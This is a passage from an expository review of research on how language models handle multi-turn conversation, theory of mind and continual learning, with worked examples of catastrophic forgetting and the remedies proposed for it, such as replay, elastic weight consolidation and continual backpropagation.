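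It isn't clear whether real conversations go better or worse than these simulations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users are passive and don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real user who read "three hours" might reply that she had forgotten to mention the melting. The paper attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports that rewriting users' messages recovers much of the lost performance.

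In other ways the simulations were generous to the models. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a model received credit for its best answer at any point, so it had several attempts. The simulated users also never changed their minds, whereas real users do.

### Newer models and longer exchanges

Newer models still do worse when instructions come in pieces, though the drop has shrunk. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, down from 39% in older models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

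*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used the same types of task but counted only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.14, Grok 4.5 by 0.16, GPT-4o by 0.19, DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.21 and Qwen3-14B by 0.22. These are absolute losses under a different scoring rule, so they can't be compared with the 39%. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than GPT-4o, which is from 2024, and this suggests modest progress since then.

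Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause its mistakes. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, 51% of the failed conversations then succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these reversals would probably have happened in any rerun. The average score over all tasks rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, so earlier replies are at most part of the problem, and some are useful.

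The loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) split up questions that require several facts. Most of the systems it tested could search a collection of documents for the answers. Across ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100, though its results varied almost twice as much from run to run.

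Some tests use follow-up questions instead of splitting up a single instruction. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 by the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where models use software tools to carry out a series of requests, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to 69%. Neither result isolates the effect of conversation, because the follow-ups may have been harder. *ToolTurns* warns that its automated judge didn't see the evidence a model had gathered for earlier requests, so it may have wrongly marked down answers that reused that evidence.

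Extra training can remove most of the drop, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used each model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw the whole request at once, and the student, which saw it in pieces, learned to respond as the teacher did. Models with 3 to 14 billion weights reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. They could already do the tasks, so training only had to teach them to do so in conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem is fundamental, though it will be harder to train a model to find out what a user wants when no complete version of the request exists.

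### Tracking what other people know

A good colleague also keeps track of what other people know. If Priya was on holiday when the manager decided to subtract refunds, she might think the new figures show a fall in sales. Noticing that someone should warn her takes theory of mind, which psychologists often test with false-belief tasks.

In one such task, a bag is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. The question is what she thinks is in the bag, and the correct answer is chocolate. To get it right, one has to keep what is in the bag separate from what Sam has had a chance to learn.

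Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave models 40 false-belief tasks. To pass a task, a model had to get the original story, three similar stories in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Earlier models passed 20% or fewer.

The extra stories matter because of Ullman's (2023) *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, a response to an early version of Kosinski's work. Ullman made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think the bag contained chocolate. It had apparently matched the story to a familiar type without working out what Sam could see. A model that made this mistake consistently would fail Kosinski's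 later test.

*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tasks. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. When asked whether the speaker knew the remark would hurt, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information. It answered correctly when asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, so it had made the inference but didn't commit to it when first asked.

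Knowing what someone believes is useful only if it affects what one does next. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this with short stories, such as one about a shopper and a closed can of mouldy crisps. The stories leave out what the characters notice, so the model has to infer that the shopper can't see the mould. It must then predict what she will do and judge whether her action was reasonable.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran this test on three small open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would get 50%, so the model must have been making the same mistake repeatedly, probably by predicting what people would do if they knew everything in the story. An assistant at work could make a similar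 mistake by stating correctly that Priya hasn't heard about the refunds and then sending her the figures without a warning.

Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score from 28.9% to 63.2%, so it could often use what it knew when prompted. Giving the model examples with answers raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Stories in which people's beliefs change from scene to scene were harder still. With seven or eight options to choose from, Llama got 20% of these questions right, or 33% with examples. The largest of the three models had 20 billion weights, so these results don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

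### The Turing test and months of shared work

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version of this test with two separate groups of participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such persona, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

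*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the idea in Finnish, because the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time and undecided in the rest. The model met the researchers' preset criterion for passing. But with so few games, the result is also consistent with judges being right about twice as often as wrong in the long run.

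These results refute the claim that people can always tell when they are talking to a machine. They are much weaker evidence about whether a machine could work with someone. Two strangers who chat for five minutes have little common ground and no reason to build much. Nothing depends on their understanding each other correctly, so a model can pass without asking a useful question. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, although it is far more useful as an assistant.

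People need fewer words the longer they work together. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, recorded pairs of people who had to refer to the same figures repeatedly. One pair needed 54 words and six turns to refer to a figure the first time, 11 words and two turns the third time, and only four words by the sixth.

Colleagues develop the same kind of shorthand. After a year, "the usual for Priya" might mean the summary, the refunds and the spreadsheet. To work this way, an assistant has to remember such agreements between sessions and notice when they no longer apply, for instance when Priya has left and her successor wants the full figures. The tests of split instructions and follow-up questions each take place within a single conversation, so a model could do well on all of them and still need the manager to explain the refunds again next month.

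## Continual learning: what it is and how well today's systems do it

If an assistant learned continually, the manager would have to explain the refunds only once. Continual learning means that a system makes lasting improvements in its work from experience during deployment, without losing useful abilities it already had. In the earlier formula from *Continual Learning Exam*, experience can change the weights, the state that the harness keeps outside them ($s$), or both.

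The formula alone is too broad a test of continual learning. A system that saved all its conversations but never reread them would change $s$ every day without getting better at anything. We also have to check that a system's later work improves because of what it kept.

### What continual learning is not

An assistant that applies a correction only for the rest of a conversation has learned in context, but not continually.

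Recalling stored facts is not enough for continual learning either. LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, consists mostly of questions about long earlier conversations. A system could correctly answer that the manager wants refunds included in a report and still prepare one that leaves them out.

In online learning, a system updates as each new example arrives rather than in large batches. The term describes only the timing of updates, and such a system might still overwrite what it learned earlier. Periodic retraining improves the next version of a system, while the version in use learns nothing.

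In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) defines continual learning more strictly, as sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example. A system that needed the correction 500 times could satisfy the formula but not this definition.

### Notes files, year-long contexts and monthly releases

Suppose the harness writes "subtract refunds from monthly sales" in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. If the reports then come out right, the system as a whole has learned, even though the model's weights haven't changed. But some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as what this manager considers a clear chart. A notes file can therefore be a form of continual learning and still not be enough for a job.

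Who decides what to write down also matters, because if the manager has to write the note herself, she is doing part of the learning for the system. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks systems in five tiers, mainly by how independently they learn. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what information a system keeps and when the system uses it. In the next, the system makes these decisions itself, and in the highest it also chooses its own research problems. The paper puts products such as Codex and Claude Cowork in the lowest tier, with early signs of the second.

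If a session never ended and its context window held everything from the past year, in-context learning would last as long as most jobs require. That should count as continual learning, even though nothing would be written to a file and no weights would change. Today's windows are too small for this. An assistant that read and wrote 50,000 tokens a day would fill a one-million-token window in 20 working days.

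A company might also train a new version of its model every month on its users' conversations. Experience would then make lasting changes to the weights. The formula allows this because it doesn't limit who runs the update or how often. But the old version would keep making the same mistake until the new one arrived, and one manager's preference would probably get lost among those of millions of other users. Asawa's definition excludes monthly releases because they don't involve online learning. That seems right, although the distinction would matter less if updates became daily and personal.

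### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa argues that in a test of continual learning, earlier items must reveal something useful for later ones, and the system must receive some evidence of how it is doing. The system also must not already know the answers from its training. A series of ordinary test questions does not test learning, because solving one mathematics competition problem seldom helps with the next. *Continual Learning Bench*, which Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, consists of six tasks with a hidden structure that the system can learn from earlier items and use on later ones. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task for realism.

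As described earlier, each system does a task twice, once with its experience of previous items and once without. To combine tasks that use different scales, the researchers divide the improvement by the most the system could have improved:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average score per item and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum. If the maximum is 1, a system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger system that went from 0.90 to 0.925 would also get 25%.

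Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness. The best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of the task in its context window and no special memory software. Its average gain was 25.4%, but the gains on individual tasks, calculated here from the published scores, varied widely.

| Task | Items | What there is to learn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast demand grows for each product type and city | 71% |
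| Answering database questions | 40 | How the database stores its information | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five studies | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

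Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the total, and the average for the other five tasks is only 16%. In the sales task, the system receives one store's figures for the past year but must forecast sales for all three stores, so a system that has kept the earlier files has far more data to work with. Learning an opponent's habits at poker requires more than keeping files, and the model with the best overall result gained almost nothing on that task.

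The 25.4% doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter as well as a person would. No one could gain 100% on the database task, since that would require answering even the first question without looking at the database, and no one could fix every bug in a single step. According to the website that Asawa and colleagues maintain, human scores for some tasks are still in preparation. Until they appear, it is hard to say how much room for improvement there is.

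### Whether memory software helps

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning does better than systems designed to manage memory. The comparison is clearest for GPT-5.4, which they tested with several harnesses. It gained 20.1% with the full history in its context window, but only 7.8% when it kept its own notepad and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run.

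But with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%. The website gives slightly different averages of 22.4% for Mem0 and 18.9% for plain context. Plain context had the higher total score, though the margins of error overlap. So the conclusion holds for some memory systems but not for Mem0.

The short tasks also favour plain context. They have between 12 and 120 items, and memory software is most useful when a history no longer fits in the context window. Asawa acknowledges in his talk that the tasks may be too short to show the limits of in-context learning. An assistant that had worked in an office for a year would have far more to keep track of.

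Retaining experience can even make a model perform worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) when it had a notepad, and 317 when it started every hand with no memory of the others. It may have applied lessons about one opponent to another, but the published results don't establish the reason.

Old knowledge can also mislead a system after the change halfway through the database task. A new column gives updated prices for electronics, but the old price column is still there. Another new column shows which purchases of office products are verified, but 30% of it is blank. A system that relies on what it learned earlier can run its usual query on the old price column and get a plausible but wrong number. Wrong answers score zero, so it would have done better to use a query or two to check first.

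Other mistakes came from giving too much weight to the latest evidence. One system decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round of feedback, it decided this was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over four years. The feedback was a single score for all 75 forecasts, so the system was largely guessing about the bed frame.

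In the disease task, a system made the opposite mistake and ignored useful evidence. Earlier studies had included the traits that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, but the fifteenth study did not. The system treated these groups as coming from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival estimates. Researchers describe the problem as a trade-off between stability (keeping what is still useful) and plasticity (changing when new evidence arrives).

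### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents on work that is closer to a real job. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task is a "ladder" of five assignments that build on each other. In one task, a company sells chips based on an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent has to find out which later bug fixes affect these chips, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security and write notices for customers.

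A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the agent must pass each level before starting the next. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. They kept the weights frozen but let each harness carry its stored notes and skills from task to task. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. When it could try again after receiving feedback on a failure, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% under the same conditions.

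The paper concludes that sustained learning from experience is difficult for current systems. That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it because every level a system never reaches counts as a failure. The table shows how Opus 5 performed when given feedback and a second attempt.

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Passed, as a share of all 120 | Passed, as a share of those that reached it |
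|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 57% | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 39% | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 33% | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 23% | 70% |

Among the ladders that reached each later level, Opus 5 passed between 66% and 85%, with no steady decline as it had more to remember. As a share of all ladders, its pass rate falls from 86% to 23%, but because a failure ends the ladder, this share would fall even if the chance of passing each level stayed the same. A system that learned nothing and had a 76% chance of passing any level it reached would pass about 47% of all levels, almost the same as Opus 5.

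The steady pass rate doesn't prove that Opus 5 was learning, either, because the ladders that reached the later levels were probably the ones that suited the model from the start. Still, later levels are harder, with an average of 37 checklist items at level 5 compared with 19 at level 1, so the model may have needed its earlier experience to keep up.

Repeating the test with the harness's memory wiped, as *Continual Learning Bench* does, would show how much the knowledge kept between tasks helps. *Continual Learning Exam* says that resetting the memory before each task would measure this, but it doesn't report such a test. The improvement from 42.2% to 47.7% doesn't isolate the effect, because feedback and a second attempt would also help a system with no long-term memory. An agent might also simply look up its previous results, since files from earlier levels remain available within a ladder.

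Some indirect evidence suggests that the harness matters. Given feedback and a second attempt, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another called OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may be better at storing and reusing experience, but it also used almost twice as many tokens, so it may simply have done more work on each assignment.

Grading errors could also affect the results. An AI grader agreed with human graders on 97% of checklist items in a sample, but a single wrong mark can fail a whole level and end the ladder.

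### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how efficiently a system learns in an unfamiliar environment. The system plays simple turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to work out how to win and then plan its moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments, while the best of four leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%.

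These percentages are not the share of games a model solved. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs ($a$) compared with a human player ($h$):

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person solves a level in 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores only 1% for that level. A score near zero could therefore mean that a model couldn't solve the levels or that it solved them very inefficiently.

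Scores rose very quickly after March. The table gives each model's result in the standard setup and, where available, in a setup that preserves more of the model's earlier thinking.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

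When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend would put models near the maximum by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in early September, at least in the adapted setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra, also in the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model gives its standard score.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup can carry forward notes that it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the older parts of long conversations. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending largely on what the software around it retained. In the formula for continual learning, the two setups differ in $s$.

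Most of the rise to 99.9% seems to have come from a better model, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% in a similar setup run by OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right to say that the model doesn't deserve the credit. The adapted setup is also arguably fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the test, rules out harnesses built specifically for it but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers.

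GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. According to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned what it observed into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so secondary figures such as the 96% are less certain than the main scores.

Part of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles before release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar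 way. ARC-AGI-3 has no comparison run without experience, so it can't separate what a model learns during a game from what it already knew about such games.

Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't work out anything new after training. They are much weaker evidence about continual learning, because a model can forget each game as soon as it ends. It never has to remember a rule for a month or notice that it has since changed. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments and says a perfect score would not prove AGI.

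### Models nobody has tested yet

The two benchmarks for continual learning lag behind the newest models. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. They run on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models from the same period or earlier. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored under 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. None of the 12 systems changes its own weights, so the 25.4% does not cover methods that do.

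*Continual Learning Exam* includes newer models, up to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody seems to have published results on it for Claude Opus 5.5, any of the Fable models, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast that both the 25.4% and the 47.7% could be badly out of date.

But newer models don't always do better at this kind of work. Given feedback and a second attempt in the same harness, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of the levels in *Continual Learning Exam*, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7%.

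## Why neural networks forget what they learned

The systems in both continual-learning benchmarks kept their weights fixed. A developer could instead continue training the weights on every new experience. But ordinary training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new abruptly loses what it learned before, even when it has room for both.

### Forgetting with two weights

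A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. It receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives the answer $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, the input is (1, 0.5) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (0.5, 1) and the right answer is 0. Training repeatedly changes each weight a little:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer and $\eta$ is a small step size. The larger an input, the more its weight changes.

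Both weights start at zero. Training on A raises the first weight twice as fast as the second, until they reach 0.8 and 0.4 and the answer on A is 1. With these weights, the answer on B is 0.8 when it should be 0. Training on B then lowers the second weight twice as fast as the first, until they reach 0.48 and −0.24. The answer on B is now correct, but the answer on A has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The second stage included no examples from A, so the growing error on A had no effect on how the weights changed.

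The weights 4/3 and −2/3 solve both tasks. Training finds them if it keeps going back to A.

| Training so far | Weights | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.80, 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A, then B | 0.48, −0.24 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.79, −0.39 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Ten rounds of A, then B | 1.32, −0.66 | 0.99 | 0 |

The network forgets task A because both tasks use both weights. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), training on B would change only the second weight, and the answer on A would stay at 1. But a network whose tasks shared no weights couldn't apply what it learned in one task to another.

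### The discovery in 1989

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that include a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had dropped to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

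People forget too, but much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers memorised pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learned a different adjective for each nonsense word. The new pairs interfered with the old ones but did not erase them. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a similar test on a network, it again forgot abruptly.

A network can also forget less than it seems to. Two researchers measured how long a network took to relearn material it no longer got right. Relearning was often very quick, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. Later work found that some forgetting involves a greater loss of knowledge.

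The general difficulty is the trade-off between stability and plasticity. In the two-weight example, freezing the weights after task A would keep A perfect and leave B wrong, while ordinary training gets B right and A wrong. One pair of weights solves both tasks, so the trade-off is avoidable here. It becomes unavoidable when the network lacks the capacity for all its tasks. If a third task required the input (1, 1) to give 1, for example, no pair of weights could solve all three.

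### Replay

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones, much like the alternating rounds in the table. According to French, every version researchers had tried by 1999 reduced forgetting. But replay requires keeping the old examples. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the store would have to grow with every task.

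Anthony Robins had already suggested a way around this in 1995. He fed random inputs into a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these artificial pairs with the new examples. The pairs roughly captured what the network had learned, so training on them helped preserve it, though less well than the original examples would have.

Language models make this idea much more practical, because they can write text that resembles their own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When the model first generated examples of the earlier tasks and then trained on them alongside examples of the new task, the forgetting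 disappeared. The same approach removed nearly all the measured forgetting in a model with a billion weights.

### Protecting important weights

Another remedy leaves out the old examples and restricts how far the important weights can move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea from research on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its brain cells grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if researchers erase that growth. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network on task B by minimising

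$$E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

$E_B$ is the error on task B, $w_i$ is a weight, and $a_i$ is its value at the end of training on A. The bracket has one entry for every weight in the network. The second term works like a set of springs pulling each weight back to its old value, and $\lambda$ sets their overall strength. $F_i$ makes a spring stiffer when task A is more sensitive to that weight. (Technically, it comes from the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if the weight moved.)

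In the two-weight example, task A is four times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. If $\lambda$ is small enough for the network still to learn B almost fully, the weights end near 0.71 and −0.35, and the answer on A is 0.53, which is better than 0.36 but well short of 1. The method penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that raising the first weight would make up for lowering the second.

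Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on recognising handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed pattern for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier patterns. Protecting all the weights equally left it too little freedom to learn new patterns, but with elastic weight consolidation it learned them and retained the old ones. They also trained a system on ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 to 1, where 1 means human level or better. With plain training, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1, while the protected system learned to play several games. Other features also helped that system, including a separate short-term store of recent experience for each game, so its improvement was not due to elastic weight consolidation alone.

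Later results were less impressive. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but found that it slightly slows new learning. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) compared several types of remedy and found that all did significantly worse than training on all the data at once.

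### Two memory systems in the brain

People can learn one thing after another, so researchers have looked to the brain for an explanation. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, which holds that the brain divides learning between two areas. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then presents stored experiences to the neocortex gradually, so that no single one overwrites older knowledge.

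On this theory, an employee would store her manager's correction about refunds almost at once, and over the following weeks it would become part of her general understanding of the accounts. A chatbot with a notes file has something like the first system, but no process uses the notes to update its weights.

Animals may also forget catastrophically under some conditions. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had first learned it, as if the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had first learned both delays together could switch quickly between them. Mixing the tasks therefore seems to help rats much as it helps networks.

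### Measuring what tasks do to each other

Forgetting is the harmful case of a more general effect, in which learning one task changes performance on another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced two measures of it. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished training on task $i$, let $b_j$ be its accuracy on task $j$ before any training, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Then

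$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

Backward transfer (BWT) is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the network has not yet trained on.

Suppose an untrained network scores 20% on task 2. After training on task 1, it scores 90% on task 1 and 30% on task 2. After it is also trained on task 2, its score on task 1 falls to 60%. Backward transfer is 60 − 90 = −30 percentage points, and forward transfer is 30 − 20 = +10 percentage points.

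In one experiment, a network learned to recognise digits at 20 different rotations, one after another. When it saw each example once, its final average accuracy was 53% and its backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes through each task's examples, accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points, so more training on each task made forgetting much worse. Elastic weight consolidation reached an accuracy of only 55% with one pass and 61% with five.

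Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method stores some examples from each task and adjusts any update that would increase the error on those examples. It reached 86% accuracy after one pass, with backward transfer of +5 points, meaning that learning later rotations improved its performance on earlier ones.

Under this definition, forward transfer measures only a network's accuracy on a task before training on it begins. A network that started at chance on every new task but learned each one in half the time the previous one took would score zero.

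### Loss of plasticity

A network that remembered everything could still fail at continual learning by becoming worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This doesn't happen in the two-weight example, because the size of each change depends only on the input and the error, however long the network has been training. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) provides theoretical and experimental evidence that deeper networks don't lose plasticity either if they are purely linear. Useful networks are not linear, and many of their units output zero when their combined input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every example gets no signal to change its incoming weights.

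Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training images. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores on new tasks would mean that the network was learning less well.

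The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, depending on the step size. In the 2023 preprint of the same work, accuracy dropped from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. It did well until the first change and progressively worse afterwards. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. So changes in the environment are not the only cause, although a robot's experience also changes with its own behaviour.

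In networks that had lost plasticity, the researchers found that more units had stopped responding, the weights had grown larger, and the remaining units had become more alike. In one series of 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to a quarter of the units stopped responding.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a few of the least useful units a fresh start. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

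$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. When a unit scores lowest in its layer, the algorithm may replace its incoming weights with new random ones and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't interfere with what the network already does. The new unit is also protected from replacement for a while, since its score of zero would otherwise make it the next one replaced. Replacements are rare, about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

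With this change, the image networks kept learning well for thousands of tasks. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, is not enough to keep a network able to learn, and that some continuing randomness is also needed. Their ImageNet results don't fully support this, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well on the digits and the robot.

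Weight decay, a similar way of keeping weights small, also seems to help language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that more weight decay during pretraining sometimes made a model worse at predicting text but better after fine-tuning. A developer who judges base models only by how well they predict text might therefore choose one that is harder to adapt.

### Lampinen's case that large models have changed the problem

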